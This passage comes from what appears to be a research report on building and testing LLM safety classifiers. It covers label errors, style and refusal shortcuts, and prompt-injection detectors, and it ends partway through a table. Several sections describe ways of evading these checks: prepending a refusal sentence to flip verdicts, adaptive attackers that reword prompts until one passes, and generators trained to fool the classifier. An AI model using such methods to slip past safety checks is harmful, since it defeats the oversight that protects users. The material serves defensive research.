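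Test sets also use different policies, so a classifier can lose points for following a policy other than the test set's. The Qwen team gave its classifier a third label, "controversial", for texts that are safe under some policies and unsafe under others. The table shows F1 for the 4-billion-parameter version when the tester counts "controversial" as unsafe and when the tester counts it as safe, and for a version trained without that label.

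| Test | No third label | Controversial counts as unsafe | Controversial counts as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| WildGuard's test | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |

Changing how disputed texts are treated shifts F1 by 12 to 16 points on three of the four tests, but it raises F1 on some and lowers it on others. The Qwen team's headline averages use whichever setting scores better on each test, which makes the classifier look better than it would with a single setting. A company that knows its policy could choose the right setting in advance.

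### Which remedies work?

Automatic validators seem good at catching gross errors. Five researchers reviewed all 1,000 records in *ATBench* (2026), a test set of records of agents at work, after automatic filters had finished. They changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict on only five records, but they corrected 165 finer labels, such as the source of the risk or the kind of harm, on 129 of the roughly 500 unsafe records. A developer who relies on such labels to balance categories needs people to check them. The reviewers belonged to the team that built the test, so they may have been reluctant to overturn its verdicts.

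People can also check a sample while there is still time to change the generator's instructions. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which presents a dataset of images and text, reviewed 4,500 images, requests and replies this way. It judged 94.3% correct and used the errors to revise its prompts before the final round of generation. If a reviewer reads only 300 randomly chosen benign examples and finds no mistakes, the error rate among the benign examples is probably below 1%.

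When items are disputed, a developer can pay people to review only those on which models disagree. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combined nine safety datasets and accepted a new label only if three models agreed on both the verdict and the categories of harm. That settled 20,133 examples, and the rest went to human annotators. This saves a lot of work, but nobody reviews the examples that all three models get wrong in the same way.

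Another remedy, known as confident learning, looks for labels that a trained model firmly rejects.

1. The developer splits the data into parts and trains a model on all but one of them. The model then scores the part left out. Repeating this gives every text a score from a model that never trained on it.
2. For each label, the developer averages the probability that the models give to that label on the texts that carry it. This average is the label's threshold.
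3. A text is suspect if its probability for the other label is above that label's threshold.

For example, if texts labelled "benign" have an average benign probability of 0.92, a "harmful" label on a text with a benign probability of 0.97 is suspect.

The Qwen team used a simpler version. It split the training data in half, trained a larger model on each half, and used each model to relabel the half it had not been trained on. On seven prompt tests, average F1 rose by 0.47 points when controversial texts counted as unsafe and by 1.10 points when they counted as safe. The 0.47-point gain came entirely from ToxicChat, where F1 rose by 3.3 points, while the changes on the other six tests cancelled out. Because the relabelling models were larger than the classifier, some of the benefit may come from imitating a stronger model rather than from removing errors.

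This kind of cleaning works best on scattered errors. If most of the benign texts on one subject are labeled "harmful", a model trained on part of the data will learn the same mistake and won't flag those labels.

It can also remove good examples, because a model may reject a correct label on a difficult text. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) discusses this problem for images. The makers of one test set kept only the images that a standard model got wrong under all 324 ways of cropping them, hoping to collect hard cases. Selecting failures this way also collects wrong labels. A developer who fills a training set with a classifier's mistakes, as in the minimax game described earlier, collects wrong labels too.

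Sending suspect texts to people is safer than deleting them. Padhi and colleagues did something similar for Granite Guardian. They trained an early version on their first batch of human labels, ran it on new examples, and asked the annotators to label the ones that were hardest for it to classify.

Even with these remedies, a test shows how well the finished classifier works only if its labels come from a different source than the training labels. If Llama Guard 3 labels both sets, a classifier that reproduces all its labels, including the mistakes, gets a perfect score. Cruz Filho and colleagues therefore did not use the teacher model to label their 6,361 test prompts. They took the labels from existing benchmarks and converted them to their own seven categories, but did not check the converted labels against human judgement.

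Rao and colleagues went further and had three people label each of 1,725 test items, dropping those on which no two agreed. They then ran GPT-4 on the rest and read every item where the model and the annotators differed. This removes many errors but also some of the most ambiguous texts, so test scores are likely to be higher than scores on live traffic.

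## Does the classifier detect attacks, or the sources of its training data?

Even a test with perfect labels can mislead if its texts come from the same sources as the training data. Suppose a developer has an uncensored model write the attacks and an aligned model write the benign prompts. A classifier can then get almost every label right by recognising which model wrote the text. Style becomes a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not make a text malicious or benign. Testing on more text from the same two models won't expose the problem, because the shortcut works there too. It stops working when the sources change (a distribution shift), as they do once real users type their own prompts.

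### How style gives away the label

Language models are fairly easy to tell apart by their writing. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers gave different models the same prompts and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each text. Its accuracy stayed high when they shuffled the words, and when they told the models what length and format to use. Even among four sizes of Qwen2.5, the classifier was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) also found that models given the same instruction use different vocabulary.

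*Beyond Via* (2026) reports lower accuracy on research abstracts that language models had polished. Its classifier was about 80–90% accurate at telling two models apart and about 60% accurate with four. Polishing leaves some of the human author's wording in place, so attacks that a model writes from scratch are probably easier to attribute to that model.

A small calculation shows how a style shortcut causes errors. Suppose the training set has equal numbers of attacks and benign texts. A certain kind of request appears in 80% of the attacks and 20% of the benign texts, while the uncensored model's style appears in 90% of the attacks and 10% of the benign texts. If the two clues are independent, the odds that a text with both is an attack are:

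$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.8}{0.2}\times\frac{0.9}{0.1} = 36$$

That is a probability of 97%. If a person makes the same malicious request in a different style, the odds fall to $4 \times \tfrac{1}{9}$, a probability of 31%, and a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 misses the attack. A harmless text in the uncensored model's style gets odds of $\tfrac{1}{4} \times 9$, a probability of 69%, and the classifier flags it. In both cases the classifier would have been right if it had used only the content, but the style had a larger effect on the odds. On a test set from the same two models, this classifier would be 90% accurate, compared with 80% if it used only the content, so the developer would have no reason to suspect a problem.

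*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reports an extreme case of this in an experiment on vision data. The researchers trained a classifier on synthetic examples with correct labels and real examples with reversed labels. It did badly on real data, but a developer who chose between models using only synthetic data would not have noticed this failure.

### Refusals as a sign of safety

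Refusals are easier to measure than style in a finished training set. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined WildGuardMix and GR-Train, two datasets for training classifiers that check an assistant's replies. GR-Train is the training set for GuardReasoner, a classifier that writes out its reasoning before its verdict. The table shows counts of the replies to harmful prompts in both datasets.

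| Kind of reply | Label | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal | Harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Anything else | Harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Anything else | Harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Total | | 21,286 | 43,074 |

A rule that classified every refusal as harmless and every other reply as harmful would match 89% of these labels in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train. The rule fails when a reply includes a refusal but still gives the harmful answer. WildGuardMix has no examples of this, so training on it would not correct this error in a classifier that had learned the rule.

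To test whether classifiers had learned it, the team added a sentence of refusal to the start of each of the 282 harmful replies in WildGuard's test set, leaving the harmful text unchanged. They tried three such sentences on each reply and counted a failure if any of them changed the verdict from "harmful" to "harmless". They then repeated the test with three control sentences that contained no refusal.

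| Classifier | Training data | Harmful replies caught before the change | Verdicts reversed by a refusal | Verdicts reversed by a control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Not public | 64.2% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Not public | 62.4% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
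| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Not public | 76.6% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Not public | 81.2% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2.0 | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2.0 | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The percentages are shares of all 282 replies. WildGuard had caught only 67% of them before the refusals were inserted, so the refusals reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. On the Aegis2.0 test set, its failure rate reached 59%. The meaning of the inserted sentence seems to matter more than any single word in it, because a fragment that didn't express a refusal had no effect and complete refusals reversed more verdicts than partial ones. Small models were usually more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family.

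Refusals affected the two Nemotron classifiers barely more than the control sentences did. The Aegis2.0 dataset includes 5,200 safe replies that its developers generated with Gemma 2 27B. Some refuse outright, while others explain the danger, offer different help or move to a safer subject. In WildGuardMix, only 18% of the harmless replies to harmful prompts do anything other than refuse.

Feng and colleagues suggest that the imbalance comes from the choice of generators. Developers often use aligned models, which tend to refuse, for the harmless replies and unaligned models for the harmful ones. But the team did not trace replies to the models that wrote them, so this link is an inference. A single generator could produce the same pattern, since most refusals are harmless. The nine classifiers also differ in size and base model. Retraining one model on balanced and unbalanced versions of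 the same dataset would show how much the imbalance matters.

The team also repaired seven of the classifiers without retraining them. They collected up to 300 cases in which a refusal had reversed a verdict, located a small set of attention heads and neurons associated with the reversals, and switched them off. The mean failure rate fell from 16.39% to 3.44%, while average F1 on unmodified replies fell only from 75.3 to 75.0. The repair also worked on two other test sets and when the refusal came later in the reply. However, the repair and the tests used the same three refusal sentences, so it may be less effective against refusals worded differently. GuardReasoner 1B still failed on 11.7% of the replies after the repair.

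The user's prompt can also distort a verdict that should depend only on the reply. *Safety Reconstructed* found that the prompt changed about 30% of decisions for WildGuard and several similar classifiers, but only 6% for its own LLaDA-Guard. LLaDA-Guard compares how well the whole text fits its learned models of harmful and harmless text. This seems to make it less sensitive to short fragments. Classifiers with separate templates for prompts and replies also largely avoid distortion by the prompt.

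### Harmless requests in the form of attacks

Classifiers can also use regularities in the form of prompts as shortcuts. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on one malicious and one benign dataset at a time. The probes were more than 98% accurate on unseen prompts from the same two datasets. On new datasets, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B recognised only 29% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 42% of those in AdvBench. A probe on the 70-billion-parameter version recognised 13% and 17%, respectively.

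The team then trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, on the same pairs of datasets. It was more than 95% accurate on most of them. Because word counts alone do nearly as well as a probe on such a test, a probe's high score is weak evidence that it detects harm.

In a more direct test, GPT-4o rewrote the malicious requests to make their subjects harmless while keeping the same grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewritten requests. When GPT-4o then paraphrased these harmless requests to change their form, the share of AdvBench rewrites that the Llama 3.1 8B probe flagged fell from 79% to 4%.

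These experiments are close to a worst case because they use only two sources, so any difference between the sources predicts the label, including differences in how people phrase a request.

*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes two regularities in prompt-injection training sets besides trigger words. Attacks tend to come at the end of the input, and security-related tasks are over-represented among them. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* points out that a "malicious" or "benign" label gives no information about intent, so classifiers tend to learn whichever clues are easiest to detect. The datasets also contain few hard negatives to counter this.

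### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Most developers combine more than two sources. Fomin tested how well this works in *When Benchmarks Lie*, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. They include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, direct and indirect injections, attempts to extract passwords, and benign text such as emails and everyday questions. With the two password games counted as one, Fomin ran a protocol called leave-one-dataset-out on 17 datasets:

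1. Set one dataset aside and train a probe on all the others.
2. Score every text in the dataset that was set aside.
3. Repeat for each dataset.
4. Pool the scores and calculate the AUROC.

Ordinary cross-validation also tests the probe on unseen texts, but it picks them at random from every dataset, so the probe has always trained on other texts from the same sources.

| Model that the probe reads | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out | Gap in points |
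|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

For Llama, a benign text ranks above an attack 22 times as often under leave-one-dataset-out as under cross-validation. Many developers hold back part of each dataset as a test set, but this would not have revealed the problem because it gave an AUROC of 0.997.

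Results vary widely between datasets. With a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe caught 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool results, when that set was left out of training, while the Qwen3.5 2B probe caught none. The Llama probe caught 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench, although both contain plain harmful requests. It also flagged 17% of the Enron emails, compared with 0.4% to 8% of the texts in the other four benign datasets. With Enron left out, most of the emails in the training data probably came from two injection datasets that are almost entirely malicious, so the probe may have learned to associate the email format with attacks.

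### Do shortcuts explain the gap?

Six of Fomin's datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely benign, so knowing which of these datasets a text came from is enough to label it. A simple classifier identified a text's dataset with 89.1% accuracy from the model's activations, and with 96.6% accuracy from sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature represents one concept.

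The gap in accuracy also appears among the five datasets with a reasonable mix of attacks and benign texts, where it averaged 12.5 points, so the one-label datasets aren't its only cause. About 10.5% of the texts appear in more than one dataset, all of them benign, but these duplicates don't explain the gap because they make the leave-one-dataset-out test easier.

To look for shortcuts directly, Fomin measured how much the weight of each feature depends on any one dataset. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ after training on everything and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight without dataset $i$, the retention of the feature is:

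$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.3 when one dataset is missing has a retention of 0.15. When features with retention below 0.5 are counted as shortcuts, they make up 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama (28%) and 22 of 50 on Gemma. The share depends heavily on the cut-off, and on Llama it rises from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

Removing the 14 shortcuts from the Llama probe changed its AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carry the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Some of the gap must come from attacks that are new to the probe. Leaving out the password games, for instance, removes nearly all password extraction from the training data. Definitions of an attack also differ between datasets, and a probe can't learn a definition without examples of it.

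Classifiers may also score well on benchmarks because they have memorised the test prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten classifiers and reported a 57.2% fall in performance on prompts that did not come from public benchmarks. It suggests that the training data may have contained benchmark prompts, although the new prompts may also have been harder.

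### Fixes that failed, and one that helped a little

Fomin tried seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its sources. The table gives the change in accuracy on left-out datasets.

| Method | What it does | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Discourages features that identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Projection | Removes the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
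| Weighting by dataset size | Gives texts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| Milder weighting by dataset size | Uses the square root of the size | −0.5 |
| Weighting by attack type | Gives each kind of attack similar weight | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | Equalises attacks and benign texts | −0.1 to 0 |
| Removing shortcut features (Gemma only) | Sets the 22 features to zero | +0.7 |

Projection had the most informative result. Removing 16 random directions instead of the ones that identify a dataset made almost no difference (−0.02 points), so the directions that identify a dataset also help to detect attacks. Projection raised accuracy by 21 points on emails from the LLMail-Inject contest but lowered it by 34 on InjecAgent. A developer therefore can't simply delete everything that reveals where a text came from. Fomin did not try every setting, and adversarial training gave unstable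 results.

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) modestly improved detection by changing which activations the probe uses. They added a short instruction to classify the message after the user's text, took the activations at the end of that instruction, and then discarded the instruction so that it didn't affect the assistant's reply. They tested this on 13 datasets, holding out one at a time. AUROC was higher than with a probe on the message alone, by 3.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B, 3.2 on Gemma 4 12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5 9B, whose probe was already very accurate.

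An instruction with meaningless class names worked almost as well as one that named malicious and benign classes, with gains of 3.6 points on Llama and 2.7 on Gemma. The benefit seems to come from having the model classify the message at all. David and Fomin describe the improvement as better ranking and don't claim that the probe now recognises harm or that the gap has closed.

### From GPT-4's examples to an agent's tool results

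Distribution shift can be severe when a developer trains on short synthetic prompts and then deploys the classifier in an agent. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, studied this with Attention Tracker, a detector from 2025 that reads a language model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next step. For each attention head, it adds up the attention on the user's instruction, $A(I)$, and on the outside data, $A(D)$, and calculates a focus score:

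$$FS = \frac{A(I)}{A(I)+A(D)}$$

Attention Tracker assumes that an injection draws attention away from the instruction, which lowers an attention head's focus score. This score is the instruction's share of the attention that the head gives to the instruction and the data combined, so a head that gives 0.3 of its attention to the instruction and 0.1 to the data scores 0.75. Attention Tracker uses examples written by GPT-4 to choose the heads where the score drops most clearly, then averages their scores. It claims that the chosen heads will work on other datasets without retraining.

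Kawasaki and Lee also built a variant, AttnDA, which uses all the heads and gives each one a weight. A head gets a large weight if its average score differs greatly between attacks and benign texts and its scores vary little within each group. The weight can be positive or negative, so AttnDA can also use heads whose focus on the instruction rises during an attack. The table gives average AUROC over five language models.

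| Training data | Detector | deepset (single messages) | AgentDojo (agent tasks) | InjecAgent (tool results) | LLMail-Inject (emails) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's examples | Attention Tracker | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4's examples | AttnDA | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| deepset | Attention Tracker | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| deepset | AttnDA | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Same benchmark as the test | Attention Tracker | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
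| Same benchmark as the test | AttnDA | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

With GPT-4's examples as training data, Attention Tracker was excellent on single messages but only slightly better than chance on AgentDojo. The synthetic text is probably not the main cause, because training on deepset gave an equally poor result. Kawasaki and Lee attribute the poor performance to the length and structure of agents' inputs, in which long tool results surround the injection. In one small model, Qwen2 1.5B, they found that 42% of attention heads focused more on the instruction during AgentDojo attacks, whereas nearly all heads focused less on it during deepset and LLMail-Inject attacks. Attention Tracker does not use the heads that focus more on the instruction, which may explain why even training on AgentDojo raised its AUROC only to 0.62.

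The AgentDojo figures come from 51 examples, and training for the last two rows included some of them. The 95% interval for AttnDA's 0.94 is wide, from 0.84 to 1.00, but still well above Attention Tracker's 0.62.

Kawasaki and Lee also trained an ordinary probe on each model's final-layer activations. Its AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.99 on the benchmark it was trained on and averaged 0.58 on the others. The LLMail-Inject contest supplied only attacks, so the researchers created the benign class by having a language model rewrite each attack email without the injection. The probe trained on this benchmark scored 0.99 on it and at most 0.59 on the others. It may have learned to separate contestants' writing from a language model's, although the lack of injections in the benign emails could also explain the high score.

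### Balancing the sources

Since removing source information from a finished classifier works badly, it makes sense to stop sources from predicting the label in the training data. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of attacks and benign texts. Model A writes a share $m$ of the attacks and a share $n$ of the benign texts, and model B writes the rest. If style identifies the author with accuracy $a$, a classifier that looks only at style can predict the label with accuracy:

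$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(2a-1)(m-n)$$

With $a = 0.9$ and a different model for each class, this is 90%. If model A writes 80% of the attacks and 20% of the benign texts, it falls to 74%. When $m$ equals $n$, it is 50%, however distinctive the two styles are.

Using one generator for both classes is the simplest way to make the shares equal. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* supports this, because its classifier could barely distinguish texts from the same model with different sampling settings. But both classes should come from exactly the same model. If a classifier can tell apart four sizes of Qwen2.5, it may also be able to tell an uncensored model from the aligned model it came from. The instructions for the two classes also need to match. If the developer asks for long attacks and short benign prompts, length will predict the label even with one generator.

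Using many generators helps only if each writes both classes, as SingGuard-NSFA's did. If half of those models had written only attacks and the other half only benign texts, a classifier could still have learned which styles belonged to which half. *Beyond Via* found that accuracy falls as the number of models rises, so this shortcut would be harder to learn with more models.

The same arithmetic applies to translations, templates and altered spellings. DeFuse's emails and template sentences are the extreme case, because every difference between the sources predicts the label. Balancing the data stops a shortcut from helping the classifier predict the label, but the classifier also needs enough examples to learn what the altered text means. Too few examples may be why HiveTraceGuard-Pro still raised extra false alarms on altered spellings.

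Balancing the sources in the training data doesn't prepare a classifier for sources missing from it. The classifier may correctly classify one model's attacks and benign prompts and still fail on human writing. A developer with several generators could estimate part of this risk by adapting Fomin's protocol to leave out one generator at a time. Testing on real attacks and real benign prompts is better still, because the classifier then can't separate the two by telling synthetic writing from human writing.

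### Fence: making synthetic attacks look real

Lakara and colleagues trained their JPMorgan classifier on real benign queries and synthetic attacks, so $m - n$ is 1. They designed their method, Fence, to lower $a$, the accuracy with which the source can be predicted from style, rather than $m - n$.

1. A generator receives harmless real queries and a written definition of what counts as an attack. It writes new attacks or turns real queries into attacks.
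2. A second language model, the discriminator, receives one real and one synthetic query. It must decide which is synthetic, using only features such as wording and fluency, and explain its choice.
3. The system summarises these explanations, separating the features that exposed synthetic queries from those that made them pass as real.
4. A third model, the optimiser, rewrites the generator's instructions to avoid the first group of features and encourage the second. The cycle repeats until it reaches a set limit or the optimiser expects no further benefit.

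Lakara and colleagues compared this with a single pass through the generator. They trained the same 1-billion-parameter model on each kind of data for two tasks: detecting prompt injections in queries to the search tool described earlier, and detecting off-topic questions to a chatbot about cash management. All test queries were real and had human labels. The last row of the table shows the score, calculated from the class sizes, of a classifier that calls every query safe.

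| Training data | Injection: macro F1 | Injection: accuracy | Off-topic: macro F1 | Off-topic: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Single pass | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| None (every query called safe) | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.77 |

The attacks in this test are real, so a classifier that had learned to flag only synthetic-looking text would label them safe and score close to the last row. The off-topic classifier trained on single-pass data did score that low. It could have learned this shortcut, but the generated questions could also have covered the wrong subjects. Both injection classifiers scored far higher, so they can't have relied mainly on synthetic style.

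Fence's advantage is less certain than the F1 scores make it seem. The 3-point accuracy gain amounts to about 17 of the 581 queries in the injection test and 6 of the 200 in the off-topic test. The off-topic classifier was still slightly less accurate than one that labels every query safe, although it did catch some off-topic questions.

When Lakara and colleagues let the optimiser improve the discriminator's instructions as well, the discriminator shifted from judging realism to judging harm, because all the synthetic queries were attacks and harmfulness was a reliable sign that a query was synthetic. They therefore kept the discriminator's instructions fixed. They don't report how often the discriminator could still identify the synthetic queries at the end, and a classifier trained for the purpose might detect differences that a prompted language model misses.

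The generator could also write some harmless queries, which would address both problems. The discriminator could then compare real and synthetic queries that are equally harmless, and synthetic style would no longer guarantee that a training example was an attack.

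## Can attackers evade these classifiers, and does retraining on new attacks help?

Testing a classifier on attacks from a dataset or generator left out of training shows how well it detects unfamiliar attacks, but those attacks weren't written to evade that classifier. In an adaptive attack, someone watches how the defence responds and changes the prompt accordingly. Fomin regards held-out tests and adaptive attacks as complementary checks to run before deployment, and notes that Nasr and colleagues defeated twelve published defences with adaptive attacks in 2025.

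### Why a fixed test set cannot measure adaptive attacks

Recall on a fixed test set is an average over prompts that somebody chose in advance. An adaptive attacker doesn't care about the average, because one prompt that gets through is enough. Suppose the attacker has $N$ harmful goals and tries a set of prompts $V_i$ for goal $i$. Let $m(x)$ be 1 if the classifier misses prompt $x$ and 0 if it catches it. The share of goals for which the attacker gets past the classifier is:

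$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{x\in V_i} m(x)$$

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures success against a classifier this way and also requires each reworded prompt to keep its harmful purpose.

Classifiers with the same recall can have very different values of $E$. Suppose an attacker tries 20 prompts for each of 100 goals, and the classifier catches 95% of the 2,000 prompts. $E$ is 100% if the 100 misses are spread evenly, one per goal, but only 5% if they all belong to five goals.

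A larger synthetic test set doesn't solve this, because the prompts in $V_i$ depend on the classifier. The attacker chooses each one after seeing the result of the last, whereas a generator wrote the test prompts without that feedback. Replaying old attacks on a retrained classifier, as Anthropic did with its red-teamers' prompts, has the same limitation.

A classifier can rank high on fixed tests and still fail against an attacker that adapts to its verdicts. The 8-billion-parameter version of YuFeng-XGuard ranked first of 35 classifiers in a comparison by Oblakov and colleagues, which used fixed tests. But an adaptive automated attacker built by Qi and colleagues got past YuFeng-XGuard for nearly 100% of harmful requests. However, Qi and colleagues count an attack as successful if the prompt passes the classifier, whether or not an assistant would then give a useful answer.

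### The retraining cycle

Developers respond to new attacks by repeating a cycle of five steps.

1. Find the misses. Red-teamers and users report some of them. Others turn up when a prompt passes the classifier and a later check flags the assistant's reply.
2. Generate variants. A single missed attack teaches the classifier little, so a generator rewrites it many times. The developer needs harmless requests in the same style too, or the style itself becomes a sign of an attack. Qi and colleagues therefore reword benign prompts in the same ways as harmful ones.
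3. Relabel. A rewrite can lose its harmful purpose. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHILLGuard*, had four language models vote on each label in their Chinese training data, with a fifth to settle ties.
4. Retrain on the old and new examples together.
5. Recheck benign traffic. The developer sets the threshold again and compares the old and new versions on the same harmless texts.

The fourth step needs the old examples because a model that trains only on new ones can lose what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Deng and colleagues and Yu and colleagues avoid it by retraining from scratch in every round. This costs more, but Yu and colleagues say it also prevents the overfitting that comes from training the same model over and over. Qi and colleagues instead continue from the previous version and compute the loss on both the reworded prompt $\tilde{x}$ and the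 original $x$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(\tilde{x}, y) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(x, y)$$

They set $\lambda$ to 1, so mistakes on ordinary prompts cost as much as mistakes on reworded ones.

The cycle can only repair misses that somebody notices. It also takes time, and until the new version is running, the attack keeps working.

### HarmAug: 25 new examples

In 2024, Lee and colleagues tested a short version of the cycle that skipped generating variants. HarmAug's classifier had an AUPRC below 0.5 on CipherChat's encoded attacks. They fine-tuned it for 200 steps on 25 encoded examples, including some of its old training data, WildGuardMix, in every step to prevent forgetting. Its AUPRC rose above 0.9 on CipherChat and stayed above 0.8 on the WildGuardMix test. The update took half as long as the same update to Llama Guard 3, which still performed poorly on the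 encoded attacks afterwards.

This is encouraging for a developer who needs to block a known attack quickly, but it is weak evidence that the classifier learned to recognise encoded attacks in general. The main account of the experiment mentions no separate test set of encoded examples, so the classifier may have been scored on the same 25 it had trained on, probably dozens of times each. All 25 were also harmful, so a classifier that flagged all encoded text would have fitted them perfectly. The WildGuardMix test would hardly reveal this problem unless it contained harmless encoded text. An adaptive attacker would respond to the update by switching encodings.

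### HiveTraceGuard-Pro: trading one error for another

Oblakov and colleagues kept retraining their classifier, which they released in September 2026. It flagged 1.6% of 4,234 benign requests in their original spelling. Its highest false positive rate on altered text was 26.2%, for requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout. The gap is partly due to the choice of requests, because the team altered only 450 of them, and the classifier already flagged 5.3% of those before any change. On the same requests, the wrong layout made false positives about five times as common.

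Training on examples of an alteration helps the classifier detect attacks that use it. When the team removed keyboard-layout examples from an earlier version's training data, that version missed 62.6% of keyboard-layout attacks, up from 35.7%. The released classifier was not trained on informal rewrites or on text in all lower case. It missed 30.7% of attacks that had been rewritten informally, its highest miss rate, but only 4.6% of those in all lower case, so an unfamiliar alteration isn't always hard to detect.

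The trouble came when the team tried to reduce both kinds of error together. Two of the changes show the pattern.

| Change | Attacks missed | Benign texts flagged | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebalance the altered examples | Keyboard layout: 6.1% to 12.5% | Keyboard layout: 35.8% to 26.2% | Released |
| Add data to reduce over-blocking | All altered attacks in the check: 9.7% to 11.6% | Keyboard layout: 26.2% to 22.2% | Rejected |

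The first change barely affected overall accuracy on altered text. F1 rose from 0.849 to 0.852, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.011 between training runs.

The team then tried six more rounds of added data and one change of training objective, checking each round for regressions on held-out texts. Three rounds added hard negatives and closely matched pairs for the classifier's judgement of replies, but each lowered one error rate on altered text and raised the other. Averaging the weights of several versions didn't help either. The team also considered copying the labels of a 32-billion-parameter teacher, but on one set of test items the teacher flagged 82.7% of benign keyboard-layout texts, while their own small model flagged 25.3%.

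Rejecting the second change in the table meant weighing false alarms against missed attacks. The change cut false alarms on OR-Bench-hard, a public set of harmless prompts that look harmful, from 61% to 20%, but it made the classifier miss about 19 more of every 1,000 altered attacks. A company whose users often ask sensitive but harmless questions, and seldom send altered attacks, might well prefer the rejected version.

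All these experiments used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so they can't show whether the trade-off comes from the data or the model's size. The team's comparison of other classifiers suggests that size matters. On altered requests, the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard flagged 12% of benign texts and missed 21% of attacks, while the 8-billion-parameter version flagged 5% and missed 15%. The larger version of YuFeng-XGuard also made fewer errors of both kinds than the smaller one. If retraining repeatedly reduces misses but adds false alarms, a developer could try a larger classifier before collecting more data.

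### Training the generator and the classifier together

Deng and colleagues automate the cycle in the minimax game described earlier by putting a generator in the attacker's place. They update the two models in turn. They use pairs of rewrites to train the generator to produce text more like the one the classifier mislabeled than the one it labeled correctly, and they retrain the classifier on its mistakes.

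*MAGIC* (2026) uses a similar alternation to train an assistant to resist attacks directly. The assistant and the attacking model take turns training. During the assistant's turn, it trains on an equal mix of harmful and benign prompts while the attacker's weights stay fixed, so the assistant has a stable set of attacks to learn from.

Deng and colleagues show how the generator's reward and its penalty for drifting, which has strength $\beta$, together shape what it writes. If $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde{x})$ is the probability that the original generator would write text $\tilde{x}$, and $p(y\mid\tilde{x})$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, the new generator writes the text with a probability proportional to:

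$$p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde{x})\; p(y\mid\tilde{x})^{-1/\beta}$$

Suppose the original generator is equally likely to write two texts, and the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second. With a penalty weight of $\beta = 1$, the new generator writes the second text 9 times as often as the first. The ratio rises to 81 with $\beta = 0.5$ and to about 3.5 billion with $\beta = 0.1$. A weak penalty therefore makes the generator write almost nothing but the few texts that fool the classifier best.

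The generator can also exploit the errors of the classifier that supplies its reward. Lee and colleagues saw this in a different experiment, where a generator wrote prompts to draw harmful replies from a language model and was rewarded with a classifier's harm score for those replies. They trained one generator with each of three small classifiers, then had Llama Guard 3 score the replies to 1,024 prompts from each generator.

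| Classifier that gave the reward | Its own average score | Llama Guard 3's average score | Diversity of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
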